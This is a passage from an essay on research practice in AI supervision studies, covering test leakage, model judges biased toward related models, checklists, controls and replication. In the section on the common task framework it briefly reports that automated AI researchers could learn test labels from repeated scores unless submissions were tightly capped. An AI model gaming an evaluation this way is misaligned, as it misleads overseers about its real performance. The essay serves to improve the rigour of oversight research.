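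It is hard to detect whether a model already learned an outcome in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies models that read central-bank statements to forecast the economy. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 may remember that inflation rose rather than infer it from a 2021 statement. Scoring above 50% when given only a date and asked what happened next doesn't prove that a model remembers, because a model whose training data didn't include the outcome may still guess better than chance. The paper therefore compares versions of one model family whose training data end at different dates, to see whether a version does better on events that its data could have contained. A single year also has too few quarters with differing outcomes to show whether a model remembers individual ones.

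The reliable solution is to ask questions before anyone knows the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests on Metaculus between bots and professional forecasters, scored so that a negative number means the bots did worse. The results were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and all but the −8.9 were statistically significant. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the professionals still led every individual bot on the current leaderboard when the analysis appeared. The analysis casts doubt on papers that report parity with the best human forecasters, because they rely on past questions.

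Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, also still led overall on ForecastBench, which continually adds questions about future events. On questions taken from prediction markets, they scored 0.40 and the best AI entrant scored 0.59, where lower is better. Good Judgment calls this "almost 50% more accurate," though it is equally correct to say that the superforecasters' error was about a third smaller. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The superforecasters' lead could also shrink quickly. The evidence supports only the narrow conclusion that a bot appeared superhuman in 2024 on questions with known answers, and that bots lost to professionals for at least the following year when the answers were not yet known.

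### Judges related to the models they grade

When no answer key exists, developers often ask a language model to grade the results. They also use language models to write training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines what happens when the judge and the model that wrote the data are the same, when one descends from the other, or when both belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favoured student models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than other known biases of model judges.

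A model judge can overrate a student even when no test questions have leaked. The student picks up its teacher's habits from the training data, and the judge shares those habits and mistakes them for quality. This is a form of non-independence, like having images from the same patient in the training and test sets. The same doubt applies to the ICM study, in which a Claude assistant beat a human-supervised one, because the judge was another of Anthropic's reward models.

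A judge can rank a student above a more accurate one if the judge and the less accurate student make many of the same mistakes. Suppose a student answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge that is also right 80% of the time marks each answer by comparing it with its own. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), so the student's measured score is 68%. If the judge shares half of the student's mistakes, the score rises to 80%, and if it shares all of them, the score is 100%. A student that is right 85% of the time, but whose mistakes are independent of the judge's, would score only 71%, below the 80% student that shares half of the judge's mistakes.

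In a supervision experiment, a student model outperforms its supervisor by avoiding the supervisor's errors. If the judge is a model related to the supervisor, it may mark the student's corrections as mistakes and give a higher score to a student that copied the supervisor's errors.

The evidence on whether model judges favour their own model family in debates is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its general ability suggested, and speculated that models prefer their own family. Khan and colleagues found no clear sign of such favouritism in their tournament. But their judge was more accurate when it had also selected the arguments than when a different model had. The selecting model predicted which arguments would persuade the judge, and it did this best when the two were the same model. Human judges still reached 88% accuracy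 with arguments that a model had selected, so using the same model to select and judge doesn't explain the whole result.

A judge's relatedness to the models it judges is less of a problem when correctness is determined independently of the judge. In all five pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues, and in the 2026 training experiment, the judge came from the same developer as the models it judged. Mathematics answers and program tests determined the scores, so a judge's favouritism could not inflate them. The relatedness could still make the results a poor guide to human oversight. The training paper acknowledges that its judge and solver have similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a superhuman model may lead to different failures.

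A judge from another company may not be independent either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models are and reports that models' mistakes are becoming more alike. Training models to follow instructions strengthens the trend. The paper's analysis of the causes is preliminary, and it considers whether question difficulty might explain some of the pattern. If the trend is real, agreement between judges from several developers is weaker evidence than it appears, because the judges may all be wrong about the same questions.

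## Research practices that would catch these errors

Supervision researchers can borrow several safeguards against leakage from applied machine learning. They also need controls of their own, because they have answers that the overseer they are simulating would not have.

### Practices from applied machine learning

Kapoor and Narayanan designed the model info sheet, a form with 21 questions. A researcher who fills it out has to argue that the test examples had no influence on the model before scoring, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the cases the claim covers. One argument can cover a whole group of inputs, such as a person's location history, so the researcher doesn't have to justify each input separately. The form takes some time to fill out, but reviewers can examine the answers when they can't check the code.

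There is little evidence that info sheets work. Kapoor and Narayanan tried them on the four faulty civil war papers and found that the sheets would have exposed every leak, but they already knew where the leaks were. Authors who had overlooked a leak might overlook it again while filling in the sheet. According to Princeton University, nobody can verify a sheet unless the analysis is computationally reproducible, which requires the code and data. One of the civil war papers described a test on new data that its posted code did not perform, and an info sheet with the same description would have falsely reassured reviewers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this risk, but point out that a precise false statement is easier to challenge than an omission.

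*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a longer checklist that covers more than leakage. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which are grouped into eight modules. Authors who use it report, among other things, how they chose the final model, how they tuned the baselines and how uncertain the scores are. Honest answers would reveal selection by test score, weak baselines and differences small enough to be noise.

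Like the audits of leakage, the REFORMS checklist does not cover research on new methods, which includes most supervision studies and the typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But Kapoor and colleagues say parts of the checklist could help with such research too. For supervision studies, the most useful part may be a requirement missing from an earlier NeurIPS checklist, that authors name the population their claim is about and justify why the test data represent it. Both would be hard to do in a paper that draws conclusions about superhuman models from school science questions.

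Checking that code produces a paper's results can take a long time. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal issue with 12 papers, all based on the same dataset. Its editors spent 13 months on the task, exchanged dozens of emails with the authors and verified seven papers. When announcing the REFORMS checklist on AI Snake Oil, its developers conceded that a checklist is "far from enough".

The common task framework relies less on researchers' honesty. An impartial third party prepares the training data, fixes the metric, keeps the test set secret and publishes a leaderboard. Entrants can't train on the test questions or process the training and test sets together. They can still learn about the test labels from repeated scores, and in the April 2026 study of automated researchers only a very tight cap on submissions prevented this. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the framework where possible,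 but warn that communities using it have tended to optimize a single accuracy metric and neglect everything else. On a leaderboard for performance gap recovered (PGR), entrants would get no credit for finding out whether students copy their supervisor's systematic errors, for example.

Secrecy also prevents only one of the five ways that Angulo and colleagues say a model can obtain answers illegitimately. The model may still have trained on the documents behind the questions, on reports of how a predicted event turned out, or on many questions built from the same template. An agent may also find the answers during the test itself. Even so, the framework is particularly useful for supervision research, because if the organizer gave entrants only weak labels and kept all the true ones, the entrants would be in nearly the same position as a real overseer.

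### Controls for supervision studies

The table lists further controls, most of which would have caught an error in at least one study discussed earlier.

| Control | Error it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log of every use of true labels | Hidden ground-truth access | Record-keeping from data preparation onwards |
| Selection by weak labels only | Gains that no overseer could obtain | A lower score |
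| Zero-shot baseline | Training that adds nothing or does harm | One pass through the test set |
| Random-label and shuffled-label baselines | Gains from learning the format | Minutes for prompts, extra training runs for students |
| Fully tuned ceiling | Inflated PGR | As much tuning as the student received |
| Raw scores beside PGR, with intervals over seeds and datasets | Lucky runs and tiny gaps | Several times as much training |
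| Second model family | Habits or memories peculiar to one family | A repeat of the main experiment |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Memorized test questions | New questions, usually few |
| Final test on untouched datasets | Methods fitted to the test set | Data the team can't use during development |
| Preregistered analysis | Comparisons chosen after seeing the results | Less freedom to change course |
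| Publication of failed attempts | The best of many tries presented as typical | Writing time, for little credit |

A log of label use depends on its author's memory and honesty. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, raise the same problem with ordinary experiment logs, which authors can edit or share selectively. They built software that watches an experiment and registers every run with an independent service, including failed and interrupted runs. The signed record shows how many runs there were and how many the authors kept. Supervision researchers could keep their true labels on a similar service and have it count each request for them.

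Such a record misses runs performed entirely outside the software, as Keita and Homan acknowledge. It would also certify a leaky experiment, since it proves only that the computation took place. The record must begin when the team prepares the data. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), for example, used a consistency rule on TruthfulQA that was derived from the true labels, and a count that started with the search would have missed this.

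Selecting by weak labels is practical, because EleutherAI did it in its replication. Researchers can also report the score from an ideal choice separately as an upper bound, which Burns and colleagues did with early stopping.

Shuffled-label baselines test something slightly different from random-label baselines. Researchers assign the supervisor's actual labels to the wrong examples, which preserves the proportion of yes answers and the spread of the supervisor's confidence but removes information about individual examples. If a complicated method scores as well with shuffled labels as with the originals, its gain comes from its other components, not from the supervisor.

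Shuffled labels can also make a baseline too easy to beat. A student trained on them for long enough will learn to give every question roughly the same answer, and will score about 50% on balanced data. A model prompted with a few randomly labeled examples is less impaired and may score much higher. Researchers should therefore run both baselines and compare the student being tested with the one that scores higher.

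Researchers should treat the ceiling model the same way as the student. If the student's predictions are averaged over 16 seeds, the ceiling's should be too. Kapoor and colleagues point out more generally that a new method may look better than it is if researchers choose its baselines by a less thorough procedure.

The number of seeds a study needs depends on the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If a student's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds and the gap is 20 points, the 95% interval for the mean PGR is about ±0.09 with five seeds and ±0.05 with ten. If the gap is only 4 points, five seeds give ±0.47, which is too wide to be useful. These figures leave out errors in the supervisor's and ceiling's scores. They also apply to a single dataset, and adding seeds cannot show that a method works on other tasks. Researchers need to compare methods across many datasets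 to test that, as EleutherAI did with 21.

A model can't have memorized the exact wording of new questions, but Angulo and colleagues point out that such questions may follow old templates. They suggest deciding in advance on changes that shouldn't affect a question's difficulty, such as different names, altered numbers or an irrelevant clause, and reporting scores on both versions. If the model can search the web, its developers also need to check its search records, since even a recent question may be online with its answer.

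Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. Angulo and colleagues preregistered a study of how well 41 documents disclose possible contamination. Before anyone had coded a document, they set a minimum level of agreement between the two coders. Two of the five items that provided a meaningful test fell short, and the team could not quietly lower the minimum because it was already published. Keita and Homan note that preregistration doesn't prove that the reported numbers came from the planned experiment. It also has limited use while researchers are still inventing a method, and works best for the final comparison.

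### A leakage sheet for an imagined paper

Suppose a paper reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can train one with 8 billion to judge whether a patch fixes a software bug. The supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, for a PGR of 0.75. The authors conclude that weak labels drew out the stronger model's knowledge of code, and that people will be able to supervise superhuman programmers in the same way. Their leakage sheet might look like this:

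| Question | Authors' answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Are related examples in both the training and test data? | No, all patches to one project stay together | None |
| Which decisions used true labels? | When to stop training, and which of five seeds to report | Stops it |
| How often did the team score models on the test set? | Once, after fixing the method | None |
| Could anything in the input give away the label? | Probably not, because the same models wrote the correct and incorrect patches in equal proportions | None |
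| Did the choice of training examples depend on their labels? | Yes, half of the patches are correct by design | Narrows it to balanced data |
| What does the untrained student score? | 68% zero-shot; random labels not tried | Stops it |
| Did the ceiling model get the same tuning? | Yes | None |
| Had the student seen the patches in pretraining? | Unknown | Narrows it to public code the model may have seen |
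| Can people judge the test cases? | Yes, by running tests | Narrows it to tasks within human ability |
| How many pairs of models and datasets? | One of each | Narrows it to this pair and dataset |

The claim can't be made if the answers show that a real overseer could not have used the method, or that the experiment can't establish that the weak labels caused the gain. It must be narrowed if the score is sound but applies to fewer cases than claimed. The sheet allows "unknown" as an answer, following Angulo and colleagues, because outsiders often can't find out what a model was trained on, and a forced yes or no would then be a guess.

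Suppose the researchers use the weak labels to decide when to stop training and report the average of all five seeds. The student's score falls from 75% to 72%, and PGR falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The student has closed a third of the gap measured from the zero-shot score of 68%, or 4 of 12 points. Prompting the untrained model with random labels brings it to 71%. With 1,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the student's one-point lead over the prompted model could easily be noise.

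The authors would have to withdraw the claim that the weak labels drew out the model's knowledge. They could still report that this model judges these patches with about 72% accuracy without accurate labels. If the model had scored 68% with random labels, the four-point gain would have been more convincing, and the authors could have kept their original explanation, but only for balanced sets of familiar, checkable patches. Either way, they would have to drop the claim about superhuman programmers, because none of the test cases resembles such a programmer's work.

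Two people might fill in such a sheet differently. The coders Angulo and colleagues recruited had poor agreement, with a median of 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about whether an item applied to a document, not about what the document contained. A question such as "Which decisions used true labels?" leaves less room for such disagreement than "Is there leakage?", but a sheet should still come with worked examples.

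### Who does the checking

Independent checks before publication seem to be rare in alignment research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study (an organized attempt to make a system fail) of its main claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. The measure is also strict, because other teams usually replicate a paper after it is published, too late for the paper to cite their work. The original weak-to-strong paper would have failed this test, even though EleutherAI later confirmed its basic finding.

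The original team's colleagues and outside researchers are good at different kinds of checking. EleutherAI could not verify OpenAI's numbers but could show that the effect extended to other models. The ICM follow-up team had ties to Anthropic and could check its settings with the original researchers, so its failed rerun was more informative than an outsider's, which might have failed because of wrong settings. Colleagues may share the original team's assumptions or hesitate to embarrass it, though there is no sign of such hesitation in the ICM follow-up.

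Neither kind of team can replace withheld materials. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these materials matter by asking four AI agents to reproduce the main results of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers.

| What the authors released | Share of all papers classified | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained models | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained models | 44% | 27% |
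| Data, but no code | 13% | 15% |

The comparison did not control for other reasons that papers without code may be harder to reproduce, and each group had only 33 or 34 papers. None of the agents ran on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger agents would probably do better. People can often reproduce a paper without its code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which Raff did this for 162 of 255 papers. But nobody can reconstruct private preference data, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, from a description.

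Coding agents could reduce the work of rerunning experiments enough to make it routine. In 2026, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* set out to test the major claims of every paper at ICML, another leading conference. According to a summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants and their agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%, and found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. A successful rerun doesn't rule out leakage either.

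### Where replications appear and who pays for them

Some of the most useful checks on supervision research have appeared outside journals and conferences. The ICM follow-up is a post on the Alignment Forum, and EleutherAI published its mostly negative results about improved training methods on its blog. Posting is quick, doesn't require a novel result, and lets other researchers reply underneath. But posts don't have to be reviewed first, and people who know a result only from the original paper may never see them. Academic hiring committees may also give little credit for them.

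NeurIPS has made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, an official track of its December 2026 meeting. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field's usual standard, novelty, does not easily reward replication, and says failed reproductions are as valuable as confirmations.

However, the rules in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* would exclude much of the replication work that supervision researchers need. A replication must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and it must concern papers that appeared in top machine-learning conferences or journals from 2025 onwards. The original weak-to-strong paper is too old because its conference version dates from 2024. Results published only on a company's blog don't qualify either. The organizers strongly recommend sharing code but don't require it.

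In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track for work that challenges earlier papers. This would suit reports of leakage better than a reproducibility track, because someone who finds that a paper's consistency rule came from the true labels has refuted part of its evidence without running any experiments.

Existing programmes could pay for replications of alignment studies, but no funder appears to have one dedicated to them. As part of its work on risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy, a major funder in that area, recommended $174,112 for events that test how well language models help people reproduce economics papers and find errors in them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has announced 60 grants under its £27 million Alignment Project, which aims to accelerate alignment research. Schmidt Sciences' *2026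 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* supports research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems.

### Whether checklists change practice

Conferences already require authors to fill in checklists, and NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review. Under its guidance, authors must provide some reasonable way to reproduce their results, but this can be a detailed description or access to a hosted model instead of released code. Access to a hosted model may be enough to check a zero-shot score, but a weak-to-strong replication also requires permission to train the model.

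An answer can satisfy the checklist and still leave out what a reader needs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) answers yes to the reproducibility question because it describes its set-up in detail and fixes its random seeds. Fixed seeds help someone rerun the code and get the same number, but they don't show whether other seeds would give a similar one.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), the largest study of checklists, analysed responses for 10,405 papers submitted to four language-processing conferences. It found that authors reported eight of ten items more often than in 50 papers from before the checklist. Some of this increase may be overstatement, because the newer figures are authors' own answers, whereas other researchers had checked the 50 older papers by hand. Reporting rates then barely changed from one conference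 to the next over about a year.

Some authors evidently filled in the checklist without much thought. Papers with more yes answers were generally accepted more often, but those with a yes for every item did worse than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of those answers were inaccurate. At NeurIPS in 2019, 39% of submissions claimed to include code, but the figure dropped to 28% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it.

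Kapoor and colleagues report that the share of NeurIPS papers with code and data available by publication rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% after the conference introduced its checklist in 2019. The checklist was part of a larger reproducibility programme that year, so the whole increase can't be credited to it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper. At two later language conferences with their own checklists, 77% of reviewers found the answers at least somewhat useful.

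Other interventions have had less success. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences, where volunteers check whether submitted code works. Only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, 44% of those ran, and the volunteer committees made no statistically significant difference. Voluntary standards may be the least effective. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review in which 211 of 216 studies mentioned no reporting standard.

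All of this evidence concerns what authors report or share. Nobody appears to have tested whether info sheets or REFORMS reduce the number of papers with data leakage. Such a test would require assigning them to some authors and not others, then auditing the code of both groups.

### The case against heavy rules

Early research on a method is mostly a search for something that works. Burns and colleagues would have tried fewer ideas early on if each one had required a preregistered analysis, several datasets and a second model family. By the time a slow replication appears, researchers may also have moved on to better models. Extra training runs burden a university group much more than a large company, so strict rules could push out the independent researchers on whom replication depends.

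General rules also fit some kinds of research badly. Magnusson and colleagues warn that overly prescriptive rules could stifle communities whose practices conference organizers don't understand well. Companies also object that full disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help someone misuse a model.

Navaie argues for stricter standards anyway, on the grounds that evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when failure would be severe or irreversible. The proposed code of practice has eight principles, requirements that vary by type of work, and four levels of disclosure for sensitive material. The argument from severity is persuasive for claims a company might rely on when deploying a model, but weaker for an early result on a small model, which nobody should rely on yet.

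A sensible compromise is to make the requirements depend on the claim. A team with a promising idea could publish it as exploratory, with raw scores, a list of the decisions that used true labels, and the zero-shot and random-label baselines. A team that presents a method as a way to supervise stronger models should also have to run the controls that need many training runs. This is feasible for small models. Five seeds, three datasets and two model families require 30 students and 30 ceiling models. Training runs in the April 2026 study took two hours or less, so these 60 would take at most 120 hours, compared with the 800 agent-hours spent on the search. The largest models would need far too much compute for this, so a team might have to run the full set of controls on smaller models and repeat only the main comparison at full size.

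The quick controls can also save time. The follow-up showing how much of ICM's gain random labels could produce came seven months after the first ICM paper. Using the same models, Shrivastava and colleagues labeled 1,000 examples with short prompts in a few minutes, so the original team could have run that prompting baseline in an afternoon.
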